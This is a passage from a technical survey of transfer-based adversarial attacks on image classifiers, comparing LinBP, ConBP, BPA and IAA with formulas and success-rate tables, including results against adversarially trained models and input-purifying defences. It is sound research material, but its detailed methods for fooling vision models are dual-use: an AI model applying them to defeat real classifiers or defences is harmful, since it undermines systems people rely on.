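SGM changes how much gradient each path carries but keeps the ReLU masks along those paths. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) skips some of these masks. The method came from an early explanation of why adversarial examples transfer.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers favour components such as ReLU because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train, but the same near-linearity lets many tiny pixel changes add up.

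Transfer is less surprising if models are nearly linear, because any large enough perturbation that points roughly along a model's loss gradient will then raise the loss. Adversarial examples would then fill broad regions of the input space, and two models could easily have some in common. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They conjectured that neural networks "all resemble the linear classifier learned on the same training set". Training such a classifier on different samples of the data produces roughly the same weights, so networks that resemble it should share its weaknesses.

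To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues crafted adversarial examples of handwritten digits on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is essentially linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the deep network and the RBF network was 54.3%, still far above the roughly 11% expected from random guessing among the nine wrong digits. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain every shared mistake.

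Agreement between small digit classifiers is weak evidence about large ImageNet models. Different ImageNet models have nearly orthogonal gradients, which would be strange if each model closely resembled the same linear classifier. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still hold, in which the behaviour that networks share is the roughly linear part. An attacker can test this by making the surrogate more linear and measuring whether its adversarial examples transfer better.

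### Removing ReLUs from a trained network

Guo and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 that classified 93.3% of clean test images correctly. They deleted every ReLU from its last two convolutional blocks and kept all the weights. The deletion damaged the network's accuracy, so they fine-tuned it and repeated the attack as training went on. The targets were a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. These are average success rates over the three, at a budget of 0.03:

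| Source of the gradient | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| Late ReLUs deleted, no fine-tuning | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| Late ReLUs deleted, best fine-tuning epoch | 56.2% | 91.5% |
| LinBP on the original VGG-19 | 57.1% | 91.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the deletion helped the iterative attack but hurt the single-step one. After one epoch (a pass through the training data), the edited network was a better surrogate than the original for both attacks. I-FGSM's success peaked around epoch 80, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, and then declined, but it stayed higher than with the original network.

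Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the network regaining accuracy and the later fall to overfitting to the training data. They also tried freezing the earlier layers and fine-tuning only the linear blocks. Success again improved at first, but then fell for longer and ended below that of the original VGG-19. They think this happened because the partly frozen network had less capacity to learn. These explanations fit the curves, but the experiments do not isolate overfitting or capacity as the cause.

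Fine-tuning might have improved the surrogate even without removing the ReLUs. To check, Guo and colleagues trained the edited architecture from scratch, and it transferred about as well as the fully fine-tuned network, so removing the ReLUs probably accounts for much of the gain. However, examples from the fine-tuned network were especially effective against the original VGG-19, while those from the network trained from scratch were no more effective against it than against other targets.

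Each deleted ReLU makes the surrogate more linear but less accurate, and an inaccurate classifier's gradients differ from those of the targets. This limits how many ReLUs an attacker can delete. Fine-tuning recovers only some of the lost accuracy, and it requires training data and a way to choose when to stop. Guo and colleagues picked the best epoch using the target models, which they acknowledge a real attacker could not do.

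### Linear backpropagation

LinBP avoids the loss of accuracy by ignoring the masks only in the backward pass. For a plain network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$ and ReLU masks $M_1, \dots, M_{d-1}$, LinBP drops the masks from layer $k$ onwards:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_x L = W_1 M_1 \cdots W_{k-1} M_{k-1}\; W_k W_{k+1} \cdots W_d \, \nabla_z L$$

The earlier masks keep their values from the forward pass. The attacker then replaces the true gradient with $\tilde{\nabla}_x L$ in FGSM, I-FGSM or any other gradient attack. In effect, LinBP sets the derivative of the chosen ReLUs to 1 for every input, whereas *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) uses a smoother derivative.

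In the table, LinBP performed about as well as the best fine-tuned network, and it needed no training. It also did much better than the edited network before fine-tuning (91.2% against 76.4% with I-FGSM), although the two have the same weights and neither masks the gradient in the late layers. For a given image, their gradients are products of the same matrices, apart from any effect of the pooling layers, except for the last factor, $\nabla_z L$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this factor is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the true label, so it determines which wrong classes the attack pushes the image towards. The edited network's predictions are damaged, so its gradient targets the wrong ones, while LinBP uses the predictions of the intact network.

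### A network with two hidden units

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows what ignoring a ReLU mask does. The hidden units have pre-activations $u_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1 - 2x_2$. The attacker wants to raise the output, $\operatorname{ReLU}(u_1) + \operatorname{ReLU}(u_2)$.

At the point $(1, 1)$, $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = -1$. The second unit is off, so its mask is 0 and the true gradient comes from the first unit alone:

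$$1\cdot(1, 1) + 0\cdot(1, -2) = (1, 1)$$

LinBP ignores the mask and adds the second unit's weights:

$$(1, 1) + (1, -2) = (2, -1)$$

The sign step therefore changes only in $x_2$, which the attacker raises with the true gradient but lowers with LinBP. They raise $x_1$ in both cases.

Against this network, LinBP does worse than the true gradient for small steps. If each input moves by $s$, the true gradient's step raises the output by $2s$. LinBP's step has no effect until $s$ reaches 1/3, when the second unit switches on, and it does not raise the output as much as the true gradient's step until $s = 1$.

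Now suppose that the target has the same weights, but adds a constant of 1.5 to its second unit. That unit is then on at $(1, 1)$, and the target's true gradient is $(2, -1)$. For small $s$, LinBP's step raises the target's output by $3s$, while the step from the surrogate's true gradient raises it by only $s$. LinBP thus relies on the two models having similar weights but differing in which units are active. If the target's second unit is off too, LinBP's step raises the output by less than the true gradient's step does.

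### Rescaling in residual blocks

In a residual network, ignoring the ReLU masks changes the derivative of a simple block from $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$ to $1 + W_i W_{i+1}$. In late layers the mask may block most units, so removing it can make the residual module's term much larger and reduce the share of the gradient that flows through the skip connection. SGM's results suggest that this hurts transfer.

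Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the module's part by a factor $\alpha_i$:

$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\lVert W_i M_i W_{i+1} \rVert_2}{\lVert W_i W_{i+1} \rVert_2}$$

This gives the linear version of the module's derivative the same overall size as the ordinary one. Each block has its own $\alpha_i$, which is computed from the derivatives, so it needs no tuning. If all the units in a block are active, the mask changes nothing, $\alpha_i$ is 1, and LinBP is identical to ordinary backpropagation.

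In the two-unit example, the true gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the linear one $\sqrt{5}$, so $\alpha \approx 0.63$ and the rescaled gradient is about $(1.26, -0.63)$. Rescaling doesn't change the signs, so on its own it would not affect the attack. It matters once a skip connection also contributes to the gradient. If the skip connection adds $(0, 0.8)$, the sum without rescaling is $(2, -0.2)$ and the attacker lowers $x_2$, but with rescaling the sum is about $(1.26, 0.17)$ and the attacker raises $x_2$.

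The factor $\alpha_i$ only restores the ordinary balance between the module and the skip connection, while SGM shifts that balance towards the skip connection. An attacker can combine the two by using $1 + \gamma\,\alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}$, where $\gamma$ is SGM's decay factor.

### Results on ordinarily trained targets

Guo and colleagues ran every attack for far more steps than the ten common elsewhere. They ran I-FGSM with a step size of 1/255 for 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, which was long enough for the baseline to stop improving.

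On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.03, LinBP raised I-FGSM's average success rate over five targets from 51.5% to 78.4%. Against the hardest target, a 272-layer network trained with heavy data augmentation and regularisation, the success rate rose from 16.6% to 41.3%.

On ImageNet they used ResNet-50 and applied LinBP to the last eight of its 16 residual blocks. They compared it with SGM and with the intermediate level attack (ILA), which starts from a finished adversarial example and pushes the output of one hidden layer further in the direction that the example has already moved it. The table gives average success rates over five targets:

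| Method, run with I-FGSM | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 22.2% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| SGM | 32.0% | 52.1% | 81.4% |
| ILA | 41.0% | 67.8% | 93.2% |
| LinBP | 46.2% | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| LinBP with SGM | 52.0% | 78.9% | 97.6% |
| LinBP with ILA | 54.2% | 83.6% | 98.5% |
| LinBP with ILA and SGM | 57.6% | 84.7% | 98.7% |

This comparison used the best of nine decay factors for SGM, so poor tuning does not explain its lower scores. Combining SGM with LinBP helps most at the smallest budget, where there is the most room to improve. The combination did better with $\gamma = 0.5$ than with 0.3, whereas SGM alone works best on ResNet-50 at about 0.2.

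LinBP also lets an attack benefit from more steps. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.03, single-step FGSM had an average success rate of 26.2% with the ordinary gradient, and running 300 steps lowered it to 22.2%. With LinBP, the success rate was 28.6% after one step and 46.2% after 300. Most of LinBP's benefit on ImageNet therefore comes from the later steps, which otherwise tend to overfit to the surrogate.

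An independent rerun supports the ImageNet result. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, used ResNet-50 and the same five target architectures, and measured 47.1% for LinBP at a budget of 0.03. LinBP also does not need so many steps, since it reached 42.7% with 20 and did no better with 600 than with 300.

The choice of surrogate and goal matters more. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a version of PGD that adds randomness at every step, LinBP raised the average success rate from 44.1% to 87.3% at a budget of 16/255. At 4/255, the average rose only from 12.1% to 19.9%, below ILA's 23.0%.

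Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, LinBP raised the targeted success rate from 0.2% to 6.7% when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but only from 0.1% to 0.3% when it was Inception-v3. On Inception-v3 itself, the attack reached the chosen class 99.98% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 4.3% with LinBP. An untargeted attack can probably tolerate a less accurate direction than a targeted one, because any wrong class counts as success.

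### Choosing the starting layer

LinBP has one main setting, the layer $k$ from which it starts ignoring masks. Starting earlier makes the backward pass more linear but takes it further from the gradient of any accurate classifier. Guo and colleagues found that success varied with $k$ on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

Huang and Kong measured how much it matters. They tried all 16 possible positions in an ImageNet VGG-19, with 100 steps and a budget of 16/255, and averaged the success rates over six targets. Starting from any of the first eight positions gave between 25.9% and 34.9%. The later positions varied far more:

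| Starting position | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 29.2% | 66.0% | 29.7% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 55.1% | 61.5% |

The late layers are clearly the better place to start, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' choice of the last two blocks. But the 36-point drop between positions 10 and 11 doesn't fit a simple trade-off between linearity and accuracy, which would produce a smooth curve. Something else about the individual layers must matter. An attacker cannot safely guess the position from the architecture, but can tune it on other models they hold, as with SGM's decay factor. Without this tuning, starting one layer too early or too late could lose more than half of the method's success.

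### Adversarially trained targets

LinBP is much weaker against targets trained to resist adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack an Inception model trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. LinBP succeeded 76.1% of the time at a budget of 0.1, but only 31.3% at 0.05 and 14.3% at 0.03. ILA, the next-best method, reached 61.5%, 25.6% and 12.7%.

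They also attacked a ResNet trained on PGD examples generated against itself. They report its error rate, which under LinBP was 48.6% at a budget of 0.1, 39.9% at 0.05 and 37.1% at 0.03. These rates look high for a robust model, but many of the errors are probably on images that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation, since the rate hardly changes between the two smaller budgets.

More recent robust models resist LinBP almost completely. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) attacked three of them with 100-step I-FGSM at a budget of 8/255, again using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets' average accuracy was 95.6% with the ordinary gradient and 95.3% with LinBP. In the same benchmark, LinBP improved transfer to ordinary targets when the surrogate used ReLU, but slightly reduced it with seven mostly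 newer surrogates that use smooth activations.

Huang and Kong tested LinBP at 16/255 against several defences that process the image. It succeeded 88.9% of the time against one that compresses and reconstructs the image with a neural network, but only 9.9% of the time against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

### Why LinBP can beat the true gradient on the surrogate

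LinBP sometimes fools the surrogate itself more often than the true gradient does. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-19, at a budget of 0.03, single-step FGSM succeeded 66.7% of the time with the true gradient and 92.5% with LinBP. As with SGM, a modified gradient can do better when the step is not very small, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

Guo and colleagues suggest viewing LinBP as a case of backward-pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed in 2018 to attack defences that hide or destroy the gradient. The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward pass, but replaces it in the backward pass with a similar function that has a usable derivative. LinBP likewise replaces ReLU with the identity function in the backward pass. The comparison is loose, since ReLU already has a usable derivative almost everywhere. But both methods let the attack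 act on parts of the network that the ordinary gradient cannot reach, such as inactive units that a larger step would switch on.

A later theoretical paper makes this more precise. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, analyse a two-layer network $V\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx)$ with $N$ hidden units and random weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. They assume that an ideal adversarial example $x^\star$ exists, and that the attacker minimises the squared distance between the network's outputs at $x$ and at $x^\star$. Averaged over the random weights, the ordinary gradient is

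$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L] = \frac{N}{2}(x - x^\star) + \frac{N}{2\pi}\left(\theta\, x^\star - \frac{\lVert x^\star\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\sin\theta\; x\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x^\star$. The LinBP gradient has only the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{\nabla}_x L] = \frac{N}{2}(x - x^\star)$$

A step against the average LinBP gradient therefore moves straight towards $x^\star$. The ordinary gradient has an extra term because some units are off at $x$ but on at $x^\star$. These units contribute to the difference in output, but their masks at $x$ block the gradient. When $x$ and $x^\star$ point in the same direction, the same units are active at both and the extra term disappears.

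From this Li and colleagues derive their main theorem. After any given number of steps $t$, the LinBP example $\tilde{x}^{(t)}$ is on average at least as close to the ideal one as the ordinary example $x^{(t)}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x^\star - \tilde{x}^{(t)}\rVert_1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x^\star - x^{(t)}\rVert_1$$

The theorem requires further assumptions. The coordinates of $x^\star$ and of the starting point come from normal distributions, and the starting point's distribution has mean zero. The attacker takes plain gradient steps and clips them to the budget, whereas I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. The step size must be small enough that the accumulated effect of the extra term stays below LinBP's remaining distance to $x^\star$ in every coordinate. This condition becomes harder to meet as the attack continues, because that distance shrinks with every step. The proof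 also uses the average gradient over random networks, while a real attack uses the gradient of a single trained network.

Experiments suggest that the result extends beyond these assumptions. In simulations of the two-layer network, LinBP gradients were about 1.65 times as long as ordinary ones, which could by itself speed up the attack. But LinBP kept its advantage when Li and colleagues normalised both gradients to the same length. In five-step I-FGSM attacks on trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.05, LinBP raised the success rate against the attacked network from 71.4% to 97.8% for VGG-16 and from 58.3% to 82.6% for DenseNet-161. After 500 steps, the success rate was 100% with either gradient.

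A second theorem gives a similar result for training the weights of a one-layer network. In that case, most of the advantage disappeared in simulation once the gradients had the same length.

Neither theorem covers transfer, because each involves only one set of weights to attack or learn, and $x^\star$ is the ideal example for the network under attack, not for a hidden target. Faster convergence on the surrogate also cannot explain LinBP's transfer results. In the 300-step ImageNet experiments, the ordinary gradient and LinBP both fooled ResNet-50 every time, and the ordinary attack had already stopped improving. At a budget of 0.03, LinBP's examples still fooled the other models about twice as often as the ordinary attack's did.

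## Smoother substitutes for ReLU and max-pooling

LinBP passes gradient back equally through every unit in the chosen layers, even those whose inputs are far below zero. Other methods use a derivative that changes gradually with the unit's input, and their results cast doubt on whether LinBP works because it is linear.

### Linear or merely smooth?

ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit's input crosses zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch the unit's gradient on or off. LinBP removes both this jump and the nonlinearity. In *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) suspected that LinBP improves transfer because it removes the jump. They already doubted the linearity hypothesis because earlier studies had found that shallow, more linear classifiers are just as vulnerable as deep ones, and that more linear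 networks tend to be more robust.

To test their suspicion, they needed a derivative that was continuous but not constant. Their method, ConBP, runs ReLU as usual in the forward pass and uses the derivative of the softplus function in the backward pass:

$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta u}), \qquad \operatorname{softplus}_\beta'(u) = \sigma(\beta u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta u}}$$

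The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply the derivative rises from 0 to 1. A very large $\beta$ reproduces ReLU's jump. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the derivative approaches 1/2 for every input, so in a network without skip connections the gradient has the same signs as LinBP's. If ConBP had done worse than LinBP, linearity would have explained at least part of LinBP's improvement in transfer.

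Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and used an ImageNet VGG19 as the surrogate. Plain I-FGSM had an average success rate of 37.7% over six targets. The table shows what happened as they changed more of the late ReLUs:

| ReLUs changed | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.7% |

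LinBP does better with three ReLUs, but with nine or more it falls well below the ordinary gradient. ConBP does best with 15. The success rates against individual targets are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images, so the small differences may be noise, but the 37-point gap in the last row is too large to be noise.

ConBP also did better on ResNet-50, where Zhang and colleagues ran both methods with and without LinBP's rescaling of the residual modules. These are average success rates over five targets:

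| Method, run with I-FGSM | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 32.0% | 38.2% | 57.2% |
| LinBP, no rescaling | 31.0% | 45.8% | 72.8% |
| ConBP, no rescaling | 59.6% | 75.2% | 91.6% |
| LinBP, rescaled | 56.4% | 73.4% | 93.4% |
| ConBP, rescaled | 66.4% | 82.4% | 96.8% |

Without rescaling, LinBP is no better than the ordinary gradient at the smallest budget. ConBP depends less on rescaling, probably because softplus's derivative is always below 1, which shrinks the gradient through the residual modules much as SGM does. The rescaled rows are the fairer comparison, and ConBP leads LinBP by 10 points in them at a budget of 0.03.

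Zhang and colleagues conclude that LinBP's success is no evidence for the linearity hypothesis, but their experiments don't fully support this. With $\beta = 0.5$, the softplus derivative stays between 0.27 and 0.73 for all inputs from −2 to 2, so ConBP's backward pass is much closer to linear than ReLU's. The experiments show that the backward pass doesn't have to be exactly linear, but they don't show that smoothness is the cause.

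### The gradient that ReLU and max-pooling cut off

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, which introduced the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), Wang, Tong and He proposed a third explanation: nonlinear layers truncate the gradient by setting parts of it to zero. ReLU and max-pooling both do this. Max-pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small window, so only that position receives any gradient in the backward pass. With two-by-two windows, three quarters of the positions receive none. Wang, Tong and He argue that truncation makes the input gradient reflect the loss less well, and that this hurts transfer.

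They tested the idea by varying the amount of truncation in ResNet-50. In one experiment they set a random share of the gradient to zero between the network's second and third stages. In two others they turned a random share of the zeros from ReLU or max-pooling into ones. The table gives average success rates over nine targets, three of them adversarially trained, for what appears from the baseline figures to be MI-FGSM at a budget of 8/255:

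| Share changed | Extra zeros | ReLU zeros turned into ones | Max-pooling zeros turned into ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.3 | 26.2% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.2% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| 0.9 | 20.1% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 32.3% | 26.0% |

Deleting half of the gradient at random caused a drop of only 1.5 points. Random zeros mostly add noise, which momentum averages out over the steps, so this experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the fixed pattern of zeros that ReLU imposes.

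The ReLU experiment is more informative and bears on the dispute over LinBP. Transfer success stopped rising once half of the zeros in ReLU's derivative had been changed to ones. At that point, an inactive unit passes back half of its gradient on average, while an active unit passes back all of it. This derivative is neither linear nor continuous, yet adversarial examples made with it transferred as well as those made with a derivative of 1 everywhere. Apparently neither property is necessary, and inactive units only need to pass back some gradient.

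With max-pooling, success peaked at a share of about 0.3 and then fell. The fall came entirely from the six ordinarily trained targets, whose average was 33.5% with the normal derivative and 29.8% with all ones. On the three adversarially trained targets, the average rose from 13.0% to 18.2%. Passing gradient to every position in a window blurs it across neighbouring pixels. The translation-invariant attack also smooths the gradient and works best on adversarially trained targets, so the blur may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this.

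Wang, Tong and He also measured how well a gradient reflects the loss. For a backward-pass vector $d$ and step size $\eta$, they define its relevance as

$$\frac{L(x+\eta d) - L(x)}{\eta}$$

On 1,000 images, BPA's vector scored 240.51 and the ordinary gradient scored 149.23. Since the ordinary gradient is the best direction for very small steps, BPA's vector must be longer or work better over a larger step. The measure does not correct for length, so the higher score is weak evidence that BPA finds a better direction.

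### BPA's derivative for ReLU

Like ConBP, BPA leaves the forward pass alone. In the backward pass it replaces ReLU's derivative with that of SiLU, a smooth activation function equal to $u\,\sigma(u)$:

$$\sigma(u)\,\big(1 + u\,(1-\sigma(u))\big)$$

This derivative is 1/2 at zero and close to ReLU's for inputs below −5 or above 5. Unlike the derivative of softplus, it is not monotonic. It peaks at about 1.1 near an input of 2.4 and is slightly negative below about −1.3.

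In the two-unit example, the pre-activations are 2 and −1, and the hidden units have weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. The SiLU derivatives are about 1.09 and 0.07, so the gradient is

$$1.09\cdot(1, 1) + 0.07\cdot(1, -2) \approx (1.16, 0.95)$$

The four rules compare as follows:

| Derivative | At 2 | At −1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| BPA (SiLU) | 1.09 | 0.07 | (1.16, 0.95) |
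| ConBP (softplus, $\beta = 0.5$) | 0.73 | 0.38 | (1.11, −0.02) |
| LinBP | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) |

BPA changes the gradient only mildly, so the attacker still raises both inputs, as with the true gradient. LinBP instead reverses the change in $x_2$, and ConBP falls almost exactly on the boundary between these two outcomes. If the target's second unit is on, BPA would miss the benefit that LinBP gains in this example. In a real layer, however, thousands of units may lie just below zero, and their small contributions can together change many of the gradient's signs.

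BPA also depends on the scale of the units' inputs. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the ReLU network's output or its LinBP gradient, but it moves the SiLU derivatives closer to ReLU's zeros and ones. Batch normalisation, which keeps inputs at a standard scale in many networks, probably limits this problem.

ResNet-50 has 17 ReLU positions. Changing only the last one improved transfer considerably. Changing more raised the success rate further until it levelled off, and against a few targets, such as PNASNet, it then fell slightly. Wang, Tong and He started from the first ReLU of the third stage. In their results, the success rate never collapsed as LinBP's did on VGG19, so starting too early harms the attack less than it does with LinBP.

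### BPA's derivative for max-pooling

For max-pooling, BPA divides the gradient among all the positions in a window, giving more to those with larger values. Position $j$ in window $w$ receives the softmax weight

$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{k\in w} e^{t z_k}}$$

The weights in each window add up to 1. Where windows overlap, a position receives the sum of its weights. Wang, Tong and He call the parameter $t$ the temperature, but a larger $t$ makes the weights more unequal, which is the opposite of how a temperature usually works. In a window with the values 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.5, ordinary max-pooling gives the first position all of the gradient. With $t = 10$, the weights are about 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 and 0.00. With $t = 1$, they are about 0.31, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.17, and with $t = 0$ each is 0.25.

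On ResNet-50, $t = 0$ gave the worst results of the values tried, though still better than plain MI-FGSM. Attack success rose with $t$ and levelled off at about $t = 10$, which became the setting for ResNet-50. The setting for VGG-19 is $t = 1$.

Giving larger values more of the gradient evidently helps. With PGD, randomly changing 30% of the zeros in the max-pooling derivative to ones left the average success rate at 17.6%, the same as with the ordinary gradient. The softmax weights raised it to 21.7%.

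Testing the two replacements separately shows that they help with different targets. These are averages for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50:

| Derivative replaced | Six ordinarily trained targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.7% | 13.3% |
| Max-pooling only | 42.3% | 18.8% |
| ReLU only | 51.5% | 17.5% |
| Both | 58.0% | 25.2% |

ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but it comes near the start of the network, and all of the gradient must pass through it to reach the image. On the adversarially trained targets, changing this single layer helped slightly more than changing the ReLUs.

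### How much BPA improves transfer

The main experiments used 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten steps. The table averages over the same nine targets:

| Backward pass | PGD, 8/255 | MI-FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| SGM | 26.3% | 34.8% | 46.9% |
| LinBP | 29.3% | 35.8% | 55.0% |
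| BPA | 37.1% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

Much of BPA's lead over LinBP comes from changing max-pooling, which LinBP does not do. When BPA replaced only the ReLU derivative, PGD's average at 8/255 was 31.0%, 1.7 points above LinBP. On ResNet-50, using SiLU's derivative instead of a constant 1 therefore mattered much less than changing max-pooling.

BPA combines well with SGM, since the two change different factors in the gradient. Together they reached 44.5% with PGD and 53.5% with MI-FGSM at 8/255. SGM used a decay factor of 0.5 throughout, which is not its best setting on ResNet-50.

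On VGG-19, which has several max-pooling layers, BPA raised PGD's average from 14.1% to 29.3%, while LinBP reached 15.0%. The LinBP result looks suspiciously low. In a CIFAR-10 test with the same type of surrogate and a budget of 8/255, Wang, Tong and He measured averages of 52.4% for the ordinary gradient, 54.1% for LinBP and 59.1% for BPA. In a similar test by Guo and colleagues, which ran 100 steps instead of ten, LinBP added 27 points to almost the same baseline. Besides the number of steps, a poorly chosen starting layer could also account for much of the difference. The VGG-19 experiments show that BPA improves on the ordinary gradient, but not that it beats a well-tuned LinBP.

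BPA also improved targeted attacks. After 300 steps of PGD on ResNet-50, it made the target models output the chosen class 9.8% of the time on average, compared with 5.8% for LinBP and 1.3% for the ordinary gradient. Its success rate was below 3% against each of the three adversarially trained target models.

BPA helps less against some defences than others. When combined with MI-FGSM, it raised the success rate from 16.6% to 34.3% against a denoiser trained on the classifier's internal features. Against a neural network that purifies the image before classification, the success rate rose only from 13.3% to 16.0%. BPA also needs a surrogate with ReLU or max-pooling layers, and transformers usually have neither.

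### Pushing images away from their class

The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) also smooths the activation function, but for a different reason. In *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) noticed that a little random noise makes some images fool several target models. Adversarial examples made from these images also transferred much better, whichever surrogate produced them. Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that these images lie in low-density regions, where models have had few similar images to learn from. An attack that moves an image into such a region should then fool many models. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) extends the idea to targeted attacks, which should move the image towards the distribution of the chosen class.

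The observation also has a simpler explanation. If random noise can cause an image to be misclassified, the image must be close to the decision boundaries of the models that misclassify it, so almost any attack on it will succeed. An image could be that close whether or not it is unusual for its class.

To turn the hypothesis into a method, Zhu and colleagues needed a measure of how directly an attack moves images away from their class. They call it the alignment between the adversarial attack and the intrinsic attack, or AAI. The "intrinsic attack" is the direction in which an image becomes less typical of its class most quickly. If $p(x \mid y)$ is the density of images $x$ in class $y$, this direction is $-\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$. AAI is its average inner product with the normalised attack direction:

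$$\mathrm{AAI} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\, d(x)\cdot\big(-\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\big) \big], \qquad d(x) = \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L\rVert_2}$$

A larger value means that the attack points more directly away from the data. (Wang, Mo and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they restate the formula, but their explanation requires it.)

Nobody knows the true density of natural images. Integration by parts removes it from the formula, provided that the density vanishes far from the data:

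$$\mathrm{AAI} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\nabla_x \cdot d(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\, v^{\top}\nabla_x\,(d(x)\cdot v) \big]$$

where $v$ is a random vector with standard normal entries. The middle expression is the divergence of the attack direction, which is positive when the directions at neighbouring images spread apart. The last one estimates it with random vectors, so that software never has to build the full matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can therefore compute AAI from the surrogate and a sample of labelled images, without a second model.

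To increase AAI, IAA replaces ReLU with softplus in a normally trained surrogate and scales down the residual modules so that the later layers have less influence. Bayesian optimisation chooses the softplus sharpness and the scale factors, as it chooses the path weights in PAS, but it scores each candidate by its AAI instead of by success against a validation model.

Zhu and colleagues report that IAA improved transfer in every case they tested and beat the best earlier methods. This supports using AAI to choose settings in practice. It is weaker evidence for the low-density hypothesis, because both changes also help for reasons unrelated to density. Softplus helps ConBP, which does not measure AAI, and PAS also gives the last layers small weights when it selects directly for transfer.

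ReLU also makes AAI hard to measure. A ReLU network is linear within each region where the same units are active, so its gradient changes mainly in jumps at the borders between regions. The formula with second derivatives leaves out these jumps when software evaluates it at individual images. Replacing ReLU with softplus spreads each jump over a range of inputs, so the formula can include it. Some of the increase in AAI may therefore come from a more complete measurement rather than a better attack direction.

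### A proof about SGM in two dimensions

Wang, Mo and colleagues used AAI to explain why SGM's decay factor helps. They consider a single residual block that maps an input $x$ with two coordinates to scores for two classes, $\hat{y} = x + g(x)$. The attack takes one step to increase the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\hat{y}_c)$, where $c$ is the true class. They prove that some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives SGM an AAI at least as high as that of the ordinary gradient, if two conditions hold everywhere in the data:

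$$\lVert \nabla_x g(x)\rVert_F \le 1, \qquad 0 \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i^2} \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The first condition keeps the module's derivative small compared with the skip connection's. The second requires each output of $g$ to be saddle-shaped or flat in some direction at every point, which excludes any module whose outputs curve upwards in all directions. Nothing suggests that trained residual modules satisfy this second condition.

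Even under these conditions, the proposition doesn't guarantee an improvement. If $g$ is linear, all its second derivatives are zero and the second condition holds. The attack direction is then the same at every image of a class with a positive loss, so its divergence is zero for every $\gamma$. SGM therefore performs the same as the ordinary gradient. A module built from ReLUs behaves the same way within each of its linear regions.

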